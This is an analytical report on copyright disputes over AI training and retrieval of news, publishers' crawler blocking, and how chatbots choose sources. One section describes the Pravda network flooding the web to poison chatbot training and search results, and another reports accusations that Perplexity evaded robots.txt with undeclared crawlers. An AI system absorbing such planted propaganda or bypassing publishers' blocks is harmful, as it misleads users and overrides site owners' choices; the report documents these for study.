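The department filed on September 1 to promote the government's policy of American dominance in AI, and it complained that compulsory licensing would amount to "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". The filing doesn't bind Stein, but its legal argument has support outside the government, including from Sag, who has written on this kind of copying for more than fifteen years and broadly agrees with it.

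According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that training and retrieval have the same purpose as the original articles, which is to deliver news to readers. They add that the defendants' own experts admit the models didn't need news to learn to generalise, so the companies had no good reason to take it. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the publishers were confusing training with web browsing, a separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news.

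This is a good answer on training, because training can't supply the result of last night's vote and so doesn't replace this morning's paper. But if browsing is the feature that brings people the news, OpenAI will find it harder to show that browsing has a different purpose from a newspaper.

The nature of the work matters less. News is largely factual, and the law protects factual writing less than fiction, so this factor slightly favors the AI companies.

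On the amount copied, the publishers point out that OpenAI took whole articles. The government relies on the 2015 Google Books ruling, in which the appeals court that reviews Stein's rulings approved Google's scanning of entire books to build a search tool. That court gave more weight to how much the public could read than to how much Google had copied, and users saw only snippets.

OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. But most conversations have nothing to do with news. If one in a hundred did, the rate among those would be about one in 8,000. And if each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, the overall rate would produce about 1,400 verbatim copies every week. The low rate still makes it hard to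 argue that people use ChatGPT to read the *Times* for free, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT closely paraphrases an article, because the expert counted only verbatim text.

Judges and lawyers disagree most about market effect. In his 2025 ruling in *Kadrey*, a suit by book authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that AI could harm writers by flooding the market with competing books, even without copying any of their sentences. He thought developers would generally need to pay for training material. The government calls this "market dilution" theory deeply flawed, because copyright has never protected writers from competition in general. It points out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and didn't owe him money for what she later published.

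The comparison is partly fair, but Didion was one person and couldn't produce books at the scale a model can. The two sides mainly disagree about whether scale changes the legal question. The comparison is also harder to apply to news, because a model can write a competing novel using its general writing ability, but a competing report of a meeting depends on someone having attended it.

Publishers can also claim that unpaid training destroys a market for licences. This argument is slightly circular, because a lost fee counts as harm only if the publisher had a right to it, which is the question before the court. The deals that OpenAI has signed don't solve this problem. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licences which grant access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market for permission to train. OpenAI's contracts largely fit that description,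 since they bundle archives with live articles, display rights and sometimes the end of a lawsuit. Nobody outside the companies knows what permission to train would have cost on its own.

### What courts have decided about training

In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training a language model on books is fair use. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative and found it fair use. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but largely because the authors had barely argued market dilution. Authors who made that argument better might have won, so *Kadrey* is a weaker precedent for AI companies than its result suggests.

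Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but held that the company had no right to build a library from pirated copies of books. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the court's approval to July 2026. Because the settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, the paper overstates its significance by treating the sum as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. A newspaper whose pages are open to everyone can't expect a similar settlement on that basis, though a newspaper might if an AI company evaded its paywall to take articles.

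The first American appeals court decision on fair use in AI training went against the company that had copied, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, places short summaries called headnotes above them. ROSS's contractors used thousands of these headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that ROSS's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

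The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, since it only returned existing text. Its reasoning may still apply beyond such systems. ROSS argued that it had used Westlaw's headnotes for a new purpose because its customers never saw them, but the court looked at the finished product. Westlaw and ROSS both helped people find law, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Using the headnotes was quicker, but the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", and ROSS could have written its own questions from some ten million free opinions.

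Both sides have tried to define how far the decision reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the reading of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. OpenAI has told Stein that its case is different. Mills goes further than either, reporting that the court barred fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That is doubtful given Brinsa's account, in which Thomson Reuters won the market factor because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (Stevens & Lee, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters had also complained of harm to an emerging market in training data, but the result seems to stand without that argument.

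Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a phrase if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong, and the criticism has some merit. A headnote restates a point of law in a sentence or two, much as a news brief restates a vote. If courts protect very short factual summaries, people can safely repeat less of the news. The court left open whether a headnote that copies a judge's exact words would be protected.

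Stein doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit. If he applies its method to training, much will depend on how he describes the product. A general-purpose model that drafts emails and translates menus is a poor substitute for a newspaper, while an answer engine that tells people this morning's news is a much better one.

### Why retrieval is harder to defend

A resident who asks ChatGPT how the council voted wants the same information as someone who opens the newspaper's report. This shared purpose gives the publishers a stronger argument against retrieval than against training. The publishers also deny that leaving their pages open gave an implied licence. They say that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they had objected anyway through their terms of use, crawler blocks and lawsuits.

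The amount copied also depends on what readers see. ChatGPT might give the vote count in one sentence or write a long summary that includes the objections and the best quotation. Google Books showed snippets too small to replace a book, but a few sentences can replace most of a short news report. In 2018, the appeals court that decided the Google Books case ruled against TVEyes, a monitoring service whose subscribers could search television news and watch clips up to ten minutes long. Retrieval probably falls between those cases, and exactly where may vary from answer to answer.

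Market harm looks like the publishers' best factor, but the law may not count most of their loss. The Reuters Institute's survey suggests that more than half of the people who get news from chatbots mostly don't open the article, and publishers earn no advertising revenue from readers who don't visit. In the Google Books case, the court reasoned that if a reader doesn't buy a book because a snippet supplied the one fact they needed, the author has lost a sale over something copyright doesn't protect. Likewise, if the resident only wanted to know the vote and ChatGPT told them only that, the newspaper's loss may be real but legally irrelevant. The Third Circuit's approach is friendlier to publishers here, since ROSS lost even though its customers saw only text that anyone may copy.

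The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has told Stein that training was likely fair use and that retrieval was likely not. This position is unusual because it agrees with OpenAI on training and with the publishers on retrieval (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Wikimedia also argues that scraping a page should not by itself count as a "use" under copyright law, which contradicts the publishers' attempt to hold OpenAI liable as soon as it acquires an article.

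Anyone may copy Wikipedia without paying, but the licence requires them to credit the source and to release adapted text under the same terms. Those conditions apply only if the copier needs permission, so OpenAI can ignore them if retrieval is fair use. If a court rules that it isn't, the *Times* could demand a fee and Wikipedia's volunteers could demand credit when a chatbot reuses their text, but not when it takes only a fact. The credit may matter more than the fee to a reader who wants to know where a claim came from.

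Wikimedia told the court that neither side had explored how retrieval disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences". Rijo questions whether the parties neglected retrieval, and the publishers' October brief does address it. Wikimedia has an interest in the outcome because a volunteer encyclopedia needs visitors. But it distinguishes two uses that both main parties sometimes blur when it suits them, and its position can't be dismissed as a bid for licence fees.

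Its argument on scraping is more debatable. A rule that covered only what a company later did with a copy, and not the copying itself, would protect researchers and archives. But a publisher would have little to object to until it could see how the company had used its work, and outsiders can see almost nothing of the training process.

The publishers have asked for summary judgment only on training, though they oppose OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions on retrieval. If Stein rejects the companies' defence on retrieval, the next step is most likely a trial, so a final answer could be years away.

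It seems that no American court has yet decided whether retrieving news for a chatbot's answer is fair use. In another New York case, Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025 to dismiss a suit by a group of publishers against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. She found it plausible that Cohere's summaries infringed even where they didn't copy word for word, because they tracked the structure and style of the articles. She was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, not whether Cohere had a fair use defence. In a suit by two News Corp companies against Perplexity, an August 2025 ruling dealt with whether the New York court could hear the case.

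### The European opinion on Google's Gemini

European law grants rights and lists exceptions to them, and it has no general fair use doctrine. Article 15 of a 2019 directive also gives press publishers a right over the online use of their publications by internet services, separate from copyright in the articles. This right does not cover very short extracts. In an earlier opinion about a dispute between Meta and Italy's communications regulator, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar said the right is meant to secure publishers a fair share of the revenue that such services earn, according to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*.

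Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed on November 3, 2026 how it should decide its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which runs free, advertising-funded websites, had sued Google over Gemini, claiming that Google had trained on its articles and had reproduced them in Gemini's answers in 2023 and 2024. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about answers.

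Advocate General Szpunar would reject the questions on training as hypothetical. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication anyway. He still discussed training, but he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

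Szpunar starts from the premise that training involves copying protected works. But Article 4 of the directive allows anyone with lawful access to material to copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations. He concludes that this exception covers training and does not unreasonably harm rights holders. AI companies may therefore train on a European newspaper's open pages unless the publisher opts out.

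Retrieval is different, because Gemini fetches the article online and uses it to answer. Szpunar treats this as an online use that the press publishers' right can cover, but not every answer would infringe. According to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Google would infringe if Gemini got around a paywall or a block on bots to reach the article, or if the answer copied the article's way of telling the story so closely that a reader no longer needed the original.

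This leaves Gemini a lot of room with the tram report. It could read the open page and tell the resident that the council approved the line by 31 votes to 24. It could not bypass a paywall to find that out, even if it wrote only one sentence. It could not retell the report from the shouting to the quarrel in different words either, because Szpunar rejects the view that paraphrasing alone makes an answer lawful. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open have implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them.

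The example Like Company itself gave probably fails the test. Its website had reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it added details that weren't there, including a special pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and critics who feared for the dolphins. An answer with so much invented detail is a poor copy, and Szpunar didn't think it appeared to infringe.

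A careful retelling of the article could have infringed Like Company's right, but a false account of it probably did not. That is sensible as copyright law but odd to a reader. The press publishers' right lets a publisher control who may reuse its text, but not whether a chatbot treats an invented pool as true.

*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study that Google funded, would leave Google freer still. It concludes that paraphrased summaries within the limits of "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15, which may be close to Szpunar's view. It differs more from Szpunar on training, which it argues is not reproduction at all because a model encodes statistical patterns. Google made the related argument in the case that Gemini stores no copies of articles and that any resemblance is incidental or a hallucination, according to the Irish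 law firm William Fry.

A different objection is economic. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. Even if the law lets publishers refuse Google, that right is worth little to those that can't afford to use it.

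The opinion does not bind the court, though the judges often follow their advocates general. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records that the judges were still deliberating after Szpunar delivered his opinion. Once they rule, the Hungarian court would have to apply their answer to the facts.

### What each outcome would do to the demand for licences

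If American courts find that both training and retrieval are fair use, AI companies would lose most of their reason to pay for open web pages, since nobody could successfully sue them for that copying. They would still pay for things they can't reach or can't get quickly enough, such as paywalled investigations and live election counts. Publishers would probably put more behind paywalls. A newspaper with the only reporter at a council vote could sell early access to the result, but perhaps for only an hour before a television station published it on its free website.

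If training is fair use and retrieval is not, as Wikimedia proposes, money would continue to shift from archives to current articles, as it has in contracts since 2024. Prices might rise less than publishers hope. An AI company that didn't want to pay could shorten its answers to bare facts, or retrieve from websites that give permission, including government pages and press releases. Publishers of criticism, analysis and reviews would gain more than publishers of routine news, because a particular critic's account of a play is harder to replace than a fact about a council vote. Chatbots might also rely more on organizations with something to promote, since those organizations willingly let AI companies copy their material for free.

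A ruling against both uses would create the greatest demand for licences. AI companies would need permission for archives as well as live pages, and would face claims over models they had already trained. It is doubtful that they could get everyone's permission. Sag argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible, while the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA told Stein that training licences are workable. AI companies might settle with the largest rights holders, as they tend to now, and drop much of the rest from their training data. The US Department of Justice fears that only the richest developers could pay, leaving a few companies in control of training. The US government wants OpenAI to win, but its warning is plausible because a fee of $50 million a year is small for OpenAI and more than most start-ups could pay.

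In Europe, a judgment that follows Szpunar would raise demand for licences more selectively. A ruling against Google could force it to pay for press content, according to Reuters (2026) and Kitson (2026), both titled *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*. Under Szpunar's test, though, Google would need licences mainly for paywalled articles, sites that block its bots and answers long enough to replace the original. It could avoid many of those fees by making Gemini's answers shorter. Training licences would be worth most to publishers that had opted out, because an AI company could lawfully copy the others' open pages without paying.

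A broader ruling for publishers also carries a risk. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe toward a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service, leaving the questions of creators' consent and revenue distribution unsolved. Google can spread the cost of a licence over a billion users, but a European start-up with a better way of answering questions about city councils would have to buy the same rights before it had any users.

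## How publishers open or close their sites to AI

While courts work out what AI companies may copy, publishers use technical controls to decide what those companies can reach. Some controls are only requests, and others block access to the page. None of them removes copies that someone already has.

### Requests to crawlers

The oldest control is robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers a site allows or blocks. A compliant crawler loads this file first and follows its rules. The newspaper can keep the tram report out of OpenAI's training text with two lines, one naming GPTBot and one disallowing every page. It could block only its archive instead, but publishers rarely do this. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the files of thousands of news sites. When a reputable site named an AI crawler, it blocked that crawler from the whole site 98.4%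 of the time.

A robots.txt file can't physically stop a crawler. The newspaper's server will send the page to any program that requests it, even one that never opened the file, and a crawler can also give a false name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite research in which the major AI crawlers that promised to follow these files generally did so, and other research that found only moderate compliance, partly because of false names. After press reports in June 2024 that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites in their sample changed their files to disallow it completely. This would probably do little against a crawler that really was ignoring the file. By May 2025, about 45% of the reputable sites had also disallowed ChatGPT-User, although OpenAI says such rules may not apply to that program.

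Robots.txt can still matter legally. In Europe, publishers can use it to opt out of the exception that otherwise lets AI companies train on open pages. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, argues that publishers could have grounds to sue a company that ignores the file, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews*.

The researchers counted 63 crawler names that AI services use, so keeping the list up to date is tedious. Google and Microsoft's Bing plan to support a single line in robots.txt that refuses training by all participating companies, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Google aims to introduce it in 2027. The line covers only training because the standards group behind it is still debating the other uses. The group's August draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference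 Vocabulary* (2026), includes a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

### Refusals, prices and leaks

The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) distinguishes declarations such as robots.txt from active controls such as paywalls and selective blocking. A paywall works well if the server sends the article only to subscribers. Some paywalls send everyone the full text and hide it in the browser, which does little to stop a program that reads the underlying page.

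A server can also refuse crawlers by name or by internet address. A crawler can evade a block on its name by giving a false one, or a block on its address by switching to another. Blocking a company's crawlers to prevent AI training may also stop the company from indexing the site for search.

Cloudflare can do this for many sites at once because their traffic passes through its network. In mid-2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default and launched a pay-per-crawl marketplace, according to Brookings. Under pay-per-crawl, a crawler that requests the tram report gets a price, and receives the report only if its operator agrees to pay. A small newspaper can therefore charge without negotiating a contract. The default block also gives Cloudflare a lot of influence over what AI companies can read, since many site owners will never change it.

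Articles can still appear in an AI system's answers when their publisher blocks its crawler. The BBC disallows Perplexity's crawler, but BBC pages made up 31% of the links to news publishers in Perplexity's answers when IPPR tested British news questions in late 2025, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*. Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawling companies, and that it had changed its agreements with them so that they would respect the file too. Even by Perplexity's account, a publisher could block its crawler and still have its pages reach Perplexity through one of these companies.

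AI companies can also get a blocked site's text without anyone evading the block. The newspaper may sell its tram report to a news portal that lets AI crawlers in, or a blogger can quote the best paragraph. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies much of the web and gives the collection away, so text from a site that blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot may still end up in training data.

### Why refusing Google costs more

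At the rates TollBit measured in late 2025, a newspaper that blocked every AI application would risk losing about 1,200 of every million visits from other sites. Blocking Google's search crawler would risk about 800,000.

Google uses that crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for ordinary search results and for the AI answers above them. Until 2026, a publisher couldn't keep a page out of AI Overviews without damaging the page's ordinary listing. Publishers now have several controls, which are easy to confuse. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains most of the differences.

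| Control | What it withholds from Google | What the publisher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | New copies of the site's pages | Nearly all visits from Google Search |
| "Nosnippet" tag | Text for AI Overviews | The preview text under its ordinary search link |
| Google-Extended, a name in robots.txt | Text for training Gemini and for live answers in the Gemini app | Links and visits from the Gemini app |
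| AI setting in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners | Text for AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Google's Discover feed | Links and visits from those features |

Google-Extended covers both training and retrieval, so a newspaper can't use it to refuse training while staying in Gemini's live answers. The new shared line will probably have the same drawback, because Google plans to treat a site that uses the line to refuse training as if it had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended.

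The Search Console setting exists because the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to provide an opt-out that doesn't affect search ranking (Stan, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, 2026). Google made it available worldwide on August 31 (Schwartz, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*, 2026). A site that opts out keeps its ordinary links, but these may sit below an AI summary Google writes from competitors' pages, so opting out doesn't bring back the readers who stop at the summary.

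Opting out may also reduce a site's visibility more than the label suggests. NewzDash, which sells visibility tracking to publishers, found that in 15.5% of the US results with a Top Stories carousel, the carousel was inside an AI Overview, but it hasn't published its sample size. Its founder thinks opted-out sites will disappear from those carousels, though Google hasn't confirmed this.

For the first few months, publishers had to decide whether to opt out without knowing how many clicks Google's AI features brought them. Google did not add click data to Search Console until December 1, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). Some publishers can no longer opt out of AI indexing because their newer deals with Google prevent it, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026).

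### Penske Media's suit

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google in 2025, before the opt-out existed. In its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026), Penske argued that publishers had long let Google copy their pages for free because Google sent them readers. It argued that Google then used the same pages for AI answers that kept readers on Google, and that a publisher could refuse only by leaving search altogether. "Almost all" of Penske's search visitors came through Google.

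In its suit, Penske also argued that in a competitive market with several large search engines, a publisher could drop one that demanded free material for AI and still get readers from the others. It pointed out that AI companies without a search monopoly were paying for similar material. It also cited a study in which AI Overviews cut clicks on the top ordinary result by as much as 34.5%. A publisher could be harmed by the arrangement and still go along with it, because losing a third of its clicks is better than losing all of them.

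Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske's suit on September 30, 2026, along with a similar one by the education company Chegg. He had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Penske's main theory required an agreement to exchange articles for visitors, but Mehta found only an expectation of visitors (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). In an earlier newspaper case, he had accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews are not separate products, according to Press Gazette.

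*Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that antitrust law could not replace legislation. Penske can appeal, and the ruling doesn't decide whether Google infringes copyright. For now, American publishers have their opt-out because a British regulator ordered one and Google chose to extend it to them.

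### Can publishers bargain?

Advocate General Szpunar wrote that his reading of European law would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that bargaining power depends on what each side can do if talks fail, and that only Google can wait. Szpunar himself had noted earlier that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them might affect a site's place in search results. A publisher that refuses Google therefore risks losing most of its readers, while Google can answer from another publisher's article.

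The best reply is that Google lets sites choose separately whether to appear in search and whether to appear in AI answers. The Hungarian case concerned Gemini, and a site can use Google-Extended to stay out of Gemini's answers without affecting search. Nearly a third of the reputable news sites studied by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues already disallowed it in January 2024. Since August 2026, publishers have had a comparable choice for AI Overviews. The UK regulator suggests that this will give them more bargaining power, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026).

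This answers Schrepel's point about search better than his point about substitutes. In IPPR's test, Gemini answered British news questions without citing the BBC, and drew most heavily on the *Guardian*. If Gemini can answer these questions without the BBC, few publishers acting alone can expect to gain much by withholding their articles. In a paper described by Search Engine Journal, competition researchers Cohen and Davies argue that an opt-out from AI Overviews gives publishers no meaningful choice over how Google uses their work. That seems too strong for a newspaper with exclusive investigations or reviews, but about right for one that mostly reports what other outlets also cover.

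### Which sites close

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an early audit of 14,000 websites, Longpre and colleagues found that restrictions on AI crawlers were rising and that sites' stated policies often didn't match their technical rules. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues later asked whether reliable and unreliable sites treat AI crawlers differently. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources, and collected robots.txt files from 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites.

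Sixty per cent of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% by January 2024, then climbed slowly to nearly 60% by May 2025, so most of the blocking began within a few months of OpenAI announcing GPTBot.

The researchers found 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, including those with no robots.txt file, so misinformation sites were 17% of the total. Among sites with a robots.txt file, a little over half of the reputable ones blocked GPTBot, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation ones. If GPTBot follows those rules, misinformation sites make up roughly 28% of the sites it can still copy. This estimate shouldn't be read as a share of anyone's training data, because it counts sites, not pages or readers, and the ratings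 lean towards English-language outlets.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites also shrinks when blocking is measured by how servers respond. When the researchers requested each site's homepage under the name of ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. Many owners of misinformation sites may not have chosen to block the crawler. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both of the Anthropic crawlers tested, only one had a matching rule in robots.txt, which suggests that a hosting or security company had set the block. Cloudflare's default may since have blocked AI crawlers from more sites of both kinds, but there are no comparable figures for 2026.

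### The Pravda network

Some publishers want AI companies to take their pages. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state claims in bulk. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about one every nine seconds, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than to persuade people directly, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

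NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Its auditors had asked about falsehoods they already knew the network was spreading, so the rate for ordinary questions is surely much lower. In another 2025 NewsGuard audit, which covered false claims in general, 28% of answers from 11 models contained false information. If chatbots do about as badly on falsehoods from other sources, the network may not be unusually effective.

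Later academic auditors were more sceptical that the network manipulates chatbots. In a preliminary study using a narrow set of questions, they put more of the blame on the uneven quality of online information. When few reliable outlets have covered a subject, a search may find little except the Pravda version. If so, flooding the web works mainly on subjects that others have neglected, and more reporting on those subjects would help more than hunting for Russian websites.

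The network's claims also spread through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, which can get the network's claims around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT. It also found that ChatGPT and Gemini had used Pravda material in answers without mentioning the network's links to Russia. An AI company that blocked every Pravda address would still have to deal with claims repeated on other sites.

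### Does closing the web lower its quality?

Licensing and blocking together plausibly make the open web a worse source for AI, because publishers who invest in reporting put it behind contracts and blocks, while propagandists leave their material free. The evidence for this difference is fairly good, at least for robots.txt.

Whether an AI company loses access to closed material depends on the company. OpenAI's contracts give it access to many sites that are closed to others. A start-up without contracts can use only the sites that remain open, if it follows the rules. The same is true of researchers and small developers who rely on Common Crawl, which 48% of the reputable sites disallowed by May 2025. Closure may therefore widen the gap between rich and poor AI developers more than it lowers the quality of the leading chatbots.

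For blocking to make a chatbot's answers worse, the developer also has to use the poorer material that remains. It could instead filter out unreliable sites, give them less weight, or have its chatbot say that it found no good source. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test any models, and they say they cannot link a site's rules to its presence in training data. NewsGuard's audits measured false answers but not whether blocking caused them. A direct test would ask the same model the same questions with and without the blocked sites available.

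Leaving sites open to AI may also reduce the supply of facts. A European Parliament study described by Brookings found that creators tend to produce less when they learn that AI companies have used their work without paying. If so, a newspaper that stays open to AI may eventually have fewer reporters to send to council meetings, and blocks that lead to payment would protect the supply of facts.

If one newspaper shut out the chatbot, the chatbot's answers about the tram vote would probably change little, because the television station also covers it. But if only the newspaper had followed a long planning dispute, the main account the chatbot could still find online might be the property developer's press release.

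## How an answer engine picks its sources

A newspaper can make an article available to every crawler, but ChatGPT can cite it only if the system searches the web, finds the page, ranks it near the top of a long list and uses something from it. AI companies describe these steps in outline, and most of the detail comes from researchers and marketing firms that send chatbots the same questions thousands of times and record the searches and links.

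### Whether to search, and for what

If an answer engine doesn't search, it has no pages to cite. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their APIs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini searched in 50.3% of cases, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash used search results in 88.2%, and Perplexity's Sonar, which can't decline to search, searched every time. When the OpenAI model didn't search, its answers still averaged over 1,300 characters. The free version of ChatGPT also doesn't search for most questions from logged-out users, according to Southern's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (2026).

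*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) recorded the searches that OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano model ran for 651 questions about American home internet. The model typically split a question into about four keyword queries, which kept only 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of the queries, and 28% included a brand the user hadn't mentioned.

Many of those brand names came from training. The model put a brand into its queries 67% of the time if it also recommended that brand for the same question without search, compared with 11% for other brands. A company that is prominent in the training text therefore has an advantage before the search begins. The same may be true of well-known newspapers, but Chen and Koudas studied only commercial questions.

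An answer engine may search in a different language from the question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ran 80 English and Chinese questions through ChatGPT's website, 20 times each on two models. For the Chinese questions, ChatGPT searched only in English in more than two-thirds of the runs. A person who asks in Chinese about a Chinese city may therefore get an answer based on what foreigners have written about it.

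How the engine searches also depends on which model the user chooses. GPT-5.5 Instant ran an average of 1.45 queries per answer, while the slower GPT-5.4 Thinking ran almost 12, on a smaller set of questions. Its later searches were also narrower, and more than half of them named a particular website.

### Where the pages come from

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search, it said the feature draws on "third-party search providers, as well as content provided directly by our partners", but the statement doesn't name the providers. The trade publication Search Engine Land found that a hidden field in the data ChatGPT sends to the browser labelled each search result "labrador", "bright", "oxylabs" or "serp". Oxylabs is the name of a company that sells web scraping. The field disappeared on July 21, 2026, so outsiders now have to guess where a result came from based on its formatting.

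ChatGPT mostly retrieves different pages from those that Google and Bing rank highly. When Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own queries through both search engines, 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, and 99% were missing from Bing's top 30. There was more overlap in websites, with about half of ChatGPT's pages coming from sites that appeared in Google's top 50.

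Google discloses more about how it picks sources. Its AI Overviews and AI Mode retrieve pages from the ordinary Search index using its core ranking systems, according to Google's guide for website owners. A page qualifies only if Google has indexed it, Google is allowed to show a preview of it, and the site's owner hasn't opted out of the AI features. The guide doesn't explain how the model chooses among the retrieved pages.

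OpenAI's equivalent filter is its search crawler. If a site allows both this crawler and the one for training, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both, so the newspaper can't always tell from its logs why OpenAI copied a page. More importantly, OpenAI has not explained whether it ranks partners' licensed articles together with crawled pages or sends them to the model by a separate route.

### From a ranked list to a link

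In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT's model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

Part of this advantage comes from position alone. The researchers gave ChatGPT's model eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied their order. It cited the same source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited a source 57% to 59% of the time regardless of position. A weak page can therefore gain some citations in ChatGPT because the search put it at the top.

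Chen and Koudas found that pages got more citations if their titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask. Marketing firms sell advice on how to earn citations, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions. Pages with such a block got 18.1% more citations when Chen and Koudas compared pages across different websites, but not when they compared pages on the same website, because the blocks are more common on popular sites.

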